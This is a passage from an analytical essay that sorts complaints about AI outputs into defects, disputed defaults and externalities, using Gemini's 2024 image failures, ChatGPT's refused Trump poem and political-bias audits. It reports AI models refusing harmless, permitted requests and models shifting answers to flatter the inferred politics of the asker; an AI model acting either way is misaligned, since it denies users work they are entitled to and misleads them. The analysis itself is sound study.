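Suppose a mother complains that a homework assistant gives other people's children only one side of the abortion debate. Her daughter does not use it. A newspaper tests the assistant and finds that it argues for one side when a child asks "Is abortion wrong?", but gives both sides when a child asks for them.

Children who ask for both sides get them, so the one-sided answer is a default, not a defect. The children who ask the open question may have lost a fuller answer, but the mother received no answer. Her loss comes from the firm's choice of default, and no other user, school or government contributed to it. If each family could choose a setting, some would keep the one-sided answers and she would still object. She cannot name any further effect on herself or her daughter, and she would have lost nothing if she had not read the newspaper. Her complaint therefore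 expresses a preference about the answers other people get.

She may still have a good moral argument, for example that a firm owes children a fair account of a serious question. That argument rests on the children's interests, and their parents might disagree with her about those interests.

Different facts would change the verdict:

| Changed fact | Question it affects | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
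| Children ask for both sides and get one | 1 | Defect |
| Her daughter uses the assistant, and a setting for both sides would satisfy the mother | 2 and 4 | Disagreement over a uniformly provided good |
| A state law requires the one-sided answer | 3 | Still a preference about others' answers, but the government is responsible |
| A classmate repeats a false medical claim from the assistant, and her daughter delays seeing a doctor | 2, 3 and 5 | Externality |

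The complaint is harder to classify if the mother says that these children will grow up, vote and change the laws she lives under. This would affect her even if she never heard of the assistant. But teachers, newspapers and neighbours also change votes, and most people regard losing an election after open argument as part of democracy. Under Buchanan and Tullock's wide definition, her loss would be an external cost of collective decisions. Under the narrow definition, her case is stronger if the assistant persuaded the children with falsehoods. Either way, she would need evidence that it changed their minds.

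### Where the procedure fails

Some complaints mix types that nobody can separate. A user who gives an answer a thumbs-down may want a better one for himself, or may want nobody to read it. Dworkin saw the same problem in voting, where a ballot does not show how much of a person's preference is personal and how much is external. This was one of his reasons for protecting some liberties as rights instead of leaving them to a majority. A company can ask users about each motive separately, but users may not know their own motives.

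The parties may also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The mother considers an answer with both sides neutral, but another parent may think it presents a grave wrong as an open question. A company could instead give each view space in proportion to its public support, describe only the law, or refuse to answer. The choice of baseline changes who can say that the default harmed them. The coin-toss baseline that Wojtowicz and colleagues use simplifies the arithmetic but is not politically neutral.

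This difficulty has a more general version. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* discusses Joseph Raz's view that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights and duties. If Raz is right, we cannot neutrally establish that the mother was harmed before working out what the firm owed her.

We can still compare two defaults. Coase admitted that he had chosen a starting herd of three steers arbitrarily, but he showed that the third steer destroys $3 of crops even if the herd starts at four. Similarly, we can ask who gains and who loses when a company moves from default A to default B, even if we disagree about which is neutral. We need the baseline only when someone claims that A has harmed them in an absolute sense.

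Finally, people have a reason to misdescribe their complaints. "This misleads voters" sounds more serious than "I dislike this", especially to a company or regulator that ignores displeasure. One check is to ask whether the complainant would still object to a default that had the same effect on voters but favored his side. Another is to ask the people he says were harmed whether they were. If he fails the first check, he may be insincere, but his claim could still be true and needs the same evidence as anyone else's.

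## Sorting the complaints about Gemini's images in 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot in early February 2024, a few days before renaming it from Bard to Gemini. The feature used Imagen 2, a model that Google said could follow instructions more accurately than its predecessor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). On 21 February, social media users began sharing pictures that the feature had got badly wrong. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) mentions Black Founding Fathers, a woman as Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Other users found that Gemini often would not draw white people. One complained that his request for more historically accurate Founding Fathers produced less accurate ones.

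Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next day, and Raghavan published the company's explanation on 23 February. Four days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of the responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail. The Star's *Google CEO blasts 'unacceptable' Gemini image generation failure* (2024) reproduces the memo.

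Pichai hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took about six months. In August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers and in English. Gemini would still not draw children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Free users were still waiting in October, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024), and got the feature later.

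### What Google confirmed about the cause

Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players would see more than one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range makes no sense. Over time, the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

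He did not explain what the tuning involved. Outsiders inferred that Google was rewriting prompts to add words about ethnicity or gender. Other companies' products made this plausible. Hammad and Sowah (2025) tested OpenAI's DALL·E for *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. They noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts behind the scenes, and suggested that this might explain why DALL·E's pictures favoured women. Raghavan's account is compatible with prompt rewriting, but also with extra training or a standing instruction to the model.

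The difference hardly matters for sorting the complaints, because Google, not other users, made the rule in each case. In a post that Morris quotes, Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, wrote that Google designed image generation to reflect its "global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended requests. The participation externality was therefore probably also zero, as with any default that a company sets by policy.

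### Wrong pictures and refused requests

A user who asks for the Founding Fathers has specified whom to draw, and portraits record what they looked like. If Gemini draws somebody else, the product has a defect. Google conceded this when Raghavan wrote that people who specify a type of person, or a cultural or historical context, should get an accurate response. Krawczyk defended showing a variety of people when users asked for a dog walker, but he also accepted that historical requests needed different treatment, so people on both sides of the argument agreed that these answers were wrong. A user who had asked for a multiracial cast, as in the musical *Hamilton*, would have had no reason to complain about the same images.

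The loss fell on customers, such as a teacher who needed a picture for a worksheet and had to look elsewhere. Many of the people who complained had lost less, because they were trying to make the product fail. One of them described a new game, which was to get Gemini to draw a white man. Their screenshots are good evidence that the defect existed, but they don't show how often ordinary users ran into it, and Raghavan gave no figure.

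The refusals were a defect for the same reason. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. But the refusals also made another complaint worse. Suppose a man asks for "a person walking a dog", gets people of several ethnicities, and would have preferred people who look like his neighbours. He has a disagreement over a uniformly provided good, because an advertising agency that sells to customers in several countries may like the same default. Normally he could change the images in five seconds by adding a word to his request. In February 2024, adding the word "white" often led to a refusal, which left him stuck with the default.

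Politicians tended to treat the two complaints as one. In a letter published by her office, US Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Google to commit to putting factual accuracy before ideological viewpoints when it trains its models. Factual accuracy determines how to draw the Founding Fathers but not the dog walker, because no fact makes one ethnicity correct for an imaginary person. A company could match the population of the United States, the world or the user's own town, and each choice would accurately reflect some population. The 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which uses the episode as an example, raises the same difficulty.

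### The claim that Gemini insulted white people

Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Fortune (2024) read Pichai's memo as an admission that Gemini had favoured ethnic minorities, but in the passage it quotes, Pichai admits to bias without saying whom it favoured.

A white user whose request Gemini refused has a customer's complaint, and the insult is part of the bad service. Musk's wider accusation concerned white people in general, most of whom had never asked Gemini for anything. Personal settings would not satisfy someone who objects on their behalf, because he objects to how a large company treats his group. However, a white person who never heard about the refusals would have lost nothing because of them. On the fifth question, then, the complaint is a preference about others' answers, unless some further injury followed.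 To establish such an injury, we would need evidence that somebody treated white people worse because of what Gemini drew, which screenshots of the drawings don't provide.

The exception for things that people come across themselves doesn't seem to apply here. Many people did come across these pictures in their feeds, but critics had posted them as proof that something was wrong with Gemini. Anyone upset by the pictures there was looking at a protest by people who shared their view of the product.

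A public slight to a group may be wrong in itself, whatever its consequences. But that argument is about respect and doesn't depend on anyone's losses, and it applies equally to an image generator that draws every thief as a Black man. Anyone who accepts it as an objection to Gemini's refusals should also accept it as a reason for the tuning that Google got wrong.

### The fear for public knowledge of history

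Some critics feared that pictures like these would mislead people about the past. This fear does describe an externality. A pupil who has never used Gemini might find a picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi-era uniform on a website, mistake it for a photograph and come away with a false idea of who served in Hitler's army. He would be harmed even if he never learned where the picture came from.

For that to happen, though, somebody has to publish the picture without saying what it is, and the pupil has to believe it. The famous pictures from February 2024 circulated as jokes and as proof of an error, so most people who saw them learned immediately that they were false. The feature had been available for only about three weeks. Google also marked images from Imagen 2 with SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated pictures, but that helps the pupil only if somebody checks for it. There is little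 evidence from the episode that the fear came true, though it was reasonable.

Correcting the defect does not remove the danger either. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested Google's later model Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. They asked it for images to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and it produced images for all 30. An image generator that follows instructions serves its customers better than Gemini did in 2024, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest customer to deceive other people. Chomnalez and Rubinson did not test whether anybody believed the images.

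### Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi

In the same week, an Indian journalist posted screenshots of Gemini answering whether three politicians were fascists. Scroll.in names them as Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Donald Trump. Gemini replied that some experts described Modi's policies as fascist. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that it cited the Hindu nationalist ideology of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a crackdown on dissent and the use of violence against religious minorities. Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) reported that Gemini's answers about Trump and Zelenskyy were much more guarded. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a BJP politician and India's minister of state for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke India's rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of its criminal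 code. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue.

Nobody had asked Gemini for a sympathetic or hostile answer. Supporters and opponents of the BJP would probably disagree about whether the answer was fair, which suggests that the dispute is about a default. They might still agree that Gemini should handle the same question about three politicians in the same way. A user who compared the answers could fairly call the product inconsistent, though a single set of screenshots does not show whether it regularly behaved this way.

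Modi was not the user in this exchange, so any harm to him would be harm to a bystander. If Gemini told many voters something false about him and he lost support, that would be an externality. Chandrasekhar charged that the answer was unlawful, but a law can forbid a statement that injures nobody. The answer is also hard to call false, because Gemini reported an accusation that critics do make, and the two sides disagree about whether it is justified. Without evidence of a further injury, the government's objection was a preference about what a chatbot should tell other people, which it could enforce by law.

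That force can also create losses. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes an advisory that the government issued to AI companies in March 2024, with a national election approaching. It required them to label systems as fallible, warn users in a pop-up that answers might be inaccurate, and embed metadata in generated content to make it traceable. Labels and pop-ups help the person who asks, whereas metadata can help someone who comes across the content later. If a company reacted to such pressure by making its chatbot avoid questions about Modi, Indian users who wanted an answer would not get one, and we would trace their loss partly to the government under the third question.

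### Two reasons for showing a range of people

Raghavan justified Google's tuning by writing that Gemini's users come from all over the world and Google wanted the feature to work well for all of them. This reason concerns only customers. Google had to choose one default for people with different tastes, and it guessed that most of them would like variety.

Researchers had already been worrying about how image generators affect people other than the user. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) audited Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They generated 100 images for each of ten descriptions, such as "an attractive person" or "a terrorist", and ten occupations, using prompts that began "a photo of the face of". An automatic classifier labelled 99% of the generated software developers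 as white, whereas 56% of software developers in the United States were white. It labelled every generated flight attendant as female, although women were only a slight majority of real flight attendants. Requests for a person stealing produced dark-skinned faces with stereotypically Black features.

Bianchi and colleagues also found requests that Stable Diffusion could not carry out. When they asked for an Ethiopian man with his car, the picture suggested poverty, and adding "wealthy" to such requests did not always help. A user who asks for a picture of wealth and gets one of poverty has encountered a defect, much like the user whom Gemini refused a picture of a white veterinarian. The two products failed in opposite political directions, but both customers had said what they wanted.

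Bianchi and colleagues' main concern, however, was harm to people who had never used the tool. They cited psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, predicts discrimination, hostility and the justification of violence against the people stereotyped. A Black man whom a shopkeeper treats as a thief suffers whether or not he knows which pictures the shopkeeper has seen. This argument is about an externality in the narrow sense. Bianchi and colleagues measured only the pictures and relied on earlier studies for their effects on viewers.

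### Do pictures change what people believe?

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) tested that step and was published on 14 February, eight days before Google paused the feature. The researchers collected the top 100 Google image results for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" or "neighbour", and paid 6,392 people to judge the gender of the faces. They compared the results with how closely words for men and women accompanied the same categories in a very large collection of news text. Gender associations were stronger in the images than in the text, for both female-leaning and male-leaning categories. The images also overrepresented men, who made up an average of about 57.5% of the faces across 685 occupations, compared with about 54% of the people in those jobs.

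They then ran an experiment with a representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom completed it. Some participants used Google to search for images of 22 occupations and others for written descriptions of them, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 for female to +1 for male. The researchers measured how far the ratings were from zero in either direction.

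People who searched for images gave ratings 0.06 further from zero than people in the other two groups, while reading text made no detectable difference. The gap was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who read text and −0.62 among those who looked at images. Participants also took a timed test of whether they more readily associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group, and still did three days later, but its difference from the text group could have been due to chance. Guilbeault and colleagues call these test results suggestive because psychologists dispute how reliable such tests are.

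The study was well designed for its question. Participants were randomly assigned to see images, the researchers published their plan beforehand, and they repeated an earlier study with a similar result. But the participants did the searching themselves, so they were users, and the pictures came from a search engine, not an image generator. Guilbeault and colleagues expect such biases to affect people's economic opportunities, but they did not measure that. For a woman to lose a job this way, an employer's beliefs would have to shift and the employer would have to act on them. In later work, summarised in the news release *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, they examined about 1.4 million images and found that women appear younger than men across occupations. This is another distortion, but the work does not establish that distorted beliefs lead to injury.

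### What newer image models draw

Researchers have since tested models that came after Imagen 2. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures in January 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used four requests that specify almost nothing about the person, and made 400 pictures per request with each model. An automatic classifier labelled 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as white. It did not label any of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black. The two models had opposite defaults for gender:

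| Request | Women in GPT Image 1.5's pictures | Women in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Balestri suggests that Gemini's lean towards women may be an overcorrection for older, male-dominated training data, but this is a guess because he could observe only the outputs. His classifier also used "white" broadly. More than half of the people Gemini drew for "a person" had skin in the middle of the scale he used, and the people GPT drew were paler. He also tested the models through the developer interface, whereas Google's 2024 tuning was in the Gemini app, which Raghavan described as separate from the underlying models. The app may still vary the people it shows.

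Generated images of people at work also remain skewed by gender. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on 8,000 images of people in 20 jobs. On average, women appeared 20 to 46 percentage points less often than in the US workforce. Women make up 48% of American scientists, but 82% to 99% of the generated scientists were men, depending on the version.

Telling an image generator to vary the people it draws can reduce stereotypes, but it can also repeat Google's mistake. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that such instructions made the people drawn by Google's Imagen 4 much more varied but had little effect on DALL·E 3. With Grok-2 Image, they often replaced one uniform result with another. The study warns that reducing stereotypes this way can produce unrealistic mixtures of people.

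### Which had the better claim to be about an externality?

The researchers' case for the remedy fits the economic definition of an externality best. They identified people outside the transaction who would be harmed without knowing the cause, and they explained how the pictures would lead to that harm. The complaints that made Google pause the feature were mostly about defects, and the wider complaint that the images were insulting was a preference about the answers other people get. Only the fear for historical knowledge resembled the researchers' case, and it had less evidence to support it. For the researchers' case, Guilbeault and colleagues showed that pictures can shift beliefs, though only slightly on average and only among the people who looked for them.

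But the researchers' argument differs from Google's, and the difference matters for users who know what they want. Google's argument treats variety as a service to customers, so a customer who asks for something else should get it, as Raghavan accepted. The researchers' argument is that variety protects outsiders, which means the customer's request isn't enough to decide what he should get. A firm that asks for fifty pictures of engineers for its brochure, all of them white men, would spread the same stereotype as a biased default, and would do so deliberately. Taken far enough, the argument would justify refusing the request. Google would need much better evidence of harm to do that, and would still have to weigh the harm against what its customers lose. The argument doesn't support showing a multiracial Continental Congress, because the stereotypes that worried the researchers concern the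 kinds of people who do a job today.

A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. When a user hasn't specified what he wants, a varied default is only a small burden if he can change it by adding one word, so even a small and uncertain benefit to outsiders could justify it. In February 2024 adding that word did not work, so the default became a much larger burden for some users.

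The number of complaints is a poor guide to whether such a benefit exists. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which 120 people estimated what share of the dots on a screen was moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points, they overstated it by about two points more than before. They believed this algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had influenced them equally. If pictures work in a similar way, an employer would not notice his idea of an engineer changing, and the applicant he turned down would be even less likely to find out. Anyone could spot the error in a picture of a Black Founding Father and post a screenshot, but an applicant who loses a job because of thousands of pictures of white engineers can't point to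 an error in any one of them.

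## Testing for disagreement: how users across parties and cultures judge the answers

A conservative and a progressive may both dislike a chatbot's answer about gun control. If the conservative finds it too left-wing and the progressive finds it too right-wing, they want different defaults. If both think it leans left and would rather read each side's case, the same change would please them both. Their complaint is then closer to one about a defect, especially if the company has promised balanced answers. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask people with different politics about the same answers.

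### A poem and a ranking

In early February 2023, a tweet showed that ChatGPT would not write a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump but would write one about Joe Biden. The tweet had 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and Elon Musk called the matter "a serious concern". Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* quotes a similar refusal that Fox News Digital received, in which ChatGPT replied that it had no personal opinions, a reason that would also have ruled out the Biden poem.

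This complaint was about a defect. The user said exactly what he wanted, and even someone who would never want a poem in praise of Trump can see that ChatGPT treated two matching requests differently. OpenAI's researchers already used the word "refusals" for replies like this, where the model should have answered. Bass (2023) reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* that the company promised later that month to fix ChatGPT's "glaring and subtle biases". Brookings' *The politics of AI* found that ChatGPT still refused in mid-April but no longer did so in early May. OpenAI could fix this without deciding what a fair view of Trump would be.

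A conservative group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that three of the chatbots had put Trump last and one had refused to answer. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law.

Here the three chatbots did what the user asked. The record can't settle the correct order, because it depends on how much weight we give to a president's policy towards Israel, his remarks about Jews and the conduct of his supporters. Republicans and Democrats would probably weigh these differently, so this looks like a dispute over a default. If the chatbots had invented a quotation to support the ranking, Bailey's complaint would have been about a defect. We also can't learn much about how any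 of the six chatbots usually answers from one question.

### Why questionnaires give unstable scores

Many researchers have measured slant by giving chatbots political quizzes designed for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes the best known, the Political Compass Test, in which people rate how far they agree with 62 statements and get separate scores for economic and social views. In 2023, Fabio Motoki and two colleagues gave ChatGPT the test 100 times and then had it answer as a Democrat or a Republican would. Its ordinary answers were much closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican. This comparison depends on how well ChatGPT imitates Democrats.

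Rozado, who has given many chatbots such tests, also tried a method without a questionnaire. He identified 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in the US Congress use disproportionately and 1,000 that Republicans do, and compared them with text from the models. But this measures vocabulary, so a chatbot that writes like an academic journal may seem to side with whichever party shares the journal's terms.

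A more basic problem is that quiz scores depend on how the quiz is given. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues showed that models gave different answers when they weren't forced to pick an option, and different answers again when they could write freely. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice and on small changes in wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found similar effects, including differences between languages. It also notes that the economic score is less stable than the social one because it rests on only 18 questions. Larger models still usually came out as left-libertarian under the standard conditions.

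Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, changed only what the models were told about the person asking. They gave six models three questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. One questionnaire also had answers from real Democrats and Republicans for comparison. On its 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70% to 77% of the time. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker described himself as a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when he described himself as a progressive Democrat.

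Törnberg and Schimmel think the standard quiz already implies a left-leaning asker. When prompted to describe the asker, most models named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Part of the imbalance may be because the models had less room to move left. Still, a conservative who mentions his politics may get quite different answers from one who doesn't.

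Something similar happens in ordinary use. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT political statements through its custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers varied with the politics it inferred, and the answers it gave without political information were most like those for left-leaning users. A default that shifts like this is no longer quite a uniformly provided good. The shift also conflicts with OpenAI's rule about explicit instructions, since these users had not asked for partisan answers.

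### What 10,007 Americans saw

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let people judge the slant instead. In a May 2025 study, they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, including whether the United States should keep the death penalty. They chose topics on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree about values. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Raters compared two answers to the same question without knowing which models wrote them. They judged whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

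*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and Musk's xAI had the second largest. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

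Fox Business gives scores for two of the models, where a negative score means a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and people saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and people saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and neither on 21.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people found them less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models, and their gain did not require another group to lose. This is the strongest evidence that the complaint is partly about something like a defect, because the researchers, not the raters, decided which answers came from the neutral instruction.

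But although the two parties agreed on the direction of the slant, they disagreed on its size. Suppose a default could be moved to the right in steps, and Democrats would consider it balanced after four steps and Republicans after ten. Both would welcome the first four steps. Republicans would see the next six as progress, while Democrats would see a growing right-wing slant. A company can therefore make a correction that both sides like and still face complaints from both. Over those six steps, the parties have a real disagreement about a good that everyone receives in the same form.

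A later round of ratings, using models available by late summer 2025, gave a similar result. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that raters found all the major models except Gemini noticeably left-leaning, with xAI's Grok furthest left. Among the five models with results broken down by party, Democrats saw a left slant in three. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than other groups did, but both parties and independents rated answers without a slant highest.

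Hall concludes that Americans want neutral answers, not echo chambers. His ratings support this less firmly than the experiment does, because people may call an answer unslanted when they agree with it. A Democrat and a Republican who both give top marks to "unslanted" answers may therefore have different answers in mind.

People also behave differently when the choice is between two slants. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) had participants choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to check facts. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. This doesn't contradict Hall, because neither option was neutral. It does show that many people prefer a chatbot from their own side to one from the other, although more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning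 one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that ranged from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political views
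- amplifying them
- offering political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral questions caused little bias, while emotionally charged ones caused a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

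OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased. A billion responses could still include almost 100,000 biased ones.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test closer to the poem dispute. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for help arguing a Republican position on healthcare paired with the same request for a Democratic position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether the replies acknowledged opposing views.

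| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regarded the top four as similar. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Gemini still came first. In a later update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

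A chatbot could score perfectly on Anthropic's main measure and still lean left by default, if it helped Democrats and Republicans equally well with their requests but gave left-wing answers to open questions. This may be why Grok did well on Anthropic's test but badly in Hall's ratings, although Hall also used different questions and judges. A high score on paired requests is evidence against the complaint about the poem, but not against the one about presidents and antisemitism.

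Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, objects to companies grading their own models because a model may not notice biases it shares with the answers it grades, its grades often differ from people's judgements, and the public has little reason to trust the result. Anthropic partly addressed the first objection by using GPT-5 as a second grader. It agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But models from different companies can still share biases.

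The graders also disagreed about what counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs that Claude did not, in which one reply only remarked that the issue was complex. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

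### Tests by outsiders in 2026

In June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a *Washington Post* test of six models on the questions from the study by Westwood and his colleagues. The Post limited answers to 30 words, and a reporter marked which side's arguments each one contained. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings.

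In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic reran the test for two of the models. He removed the word limit, then all the Post's style instructions. Finally, he excluded questions on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
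|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, in the rerun | About 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's instructions also told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The rerun suggests that the word "essay" led them to argue for one side, though the differences in this part were within the margin of error. Schaul notes that the larger study used the same instructions but asked for longer answers, so its raters may also have seen more one-sided answers than ordinary users get.

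However, an answer can mention both sides and still favor one. Under stricter scoring, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, even without the fringe questions. Two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers, so Hall's objections also apply here. The rerun undermines the 80% figure but not the finding of a leftward lean.

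Arya's result raises a different complaint, that the product is not what was advertised. Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet in the Post's test the chatbot gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. A subscriber who chose it for conservative answers has reason to call it defective. He would have a weaker case if he got the same answers from a chatbot whose maker had promised nothing about its politics. Arya's result also suggests that dissatisfied conservatives cannot count on getting the answers they want by switching to another product.

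Some faults, such as factual errors about an election, make an answer defective whichever party the user supports. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The combined figure doesn't show how many answers were biased, but nearly 36% contained a factual error.

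### Whose culture is the default?

In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with people in 107 countries and territories. They placed each model on a map of the world's cultures using its answers to ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as religion, abortion and trust. All five models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person from a given country. For GPT-4 and the two later models, this brought the answers closer to local people's answers in 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

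This suggests that the default can be changed, but not reliably, since the instruction fails for about a fifth of countries or more. Asking for "an average person" can also produce a stereotype, and individual users differ from their country's average. Tao and colleagues also didn't ask people what they wanted from a chatbot. A Jordanian engineer may want it to share his views on religion, or he may only want help designing a bridge.

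*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people born or living in 75 countries would instruct an AI model to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other single value. People who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as claims with sources, expert opinion or even unpopular views. Some people wanted strict limits on what the AI would say, and others rejected them. These are real disagreements over a shared default, though the answers were short and all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers.

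Even when a user says what he wants, the default can depend on which sources are easiest to find. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models the profiles of invented Japanese voters and asked which party each voter should support. All five recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing policy views, even though other parties held identical positions on those issues. The researchers traced this to the information available to the models. A left-wing voter who wanted to know all his options would have reason to call this a defect, and a conservative could agree.

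In early 2026, researchers in Denmark tested several leading chatbots on statements from the online tests that match voters with candidates. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice, according to the headline of University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). A correction based on American opinion might not help Danish users, because an answer in favour of public healthcare could look left-wing in Texas but unremarkable in Copenhagen.

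### Can a default be neutral?

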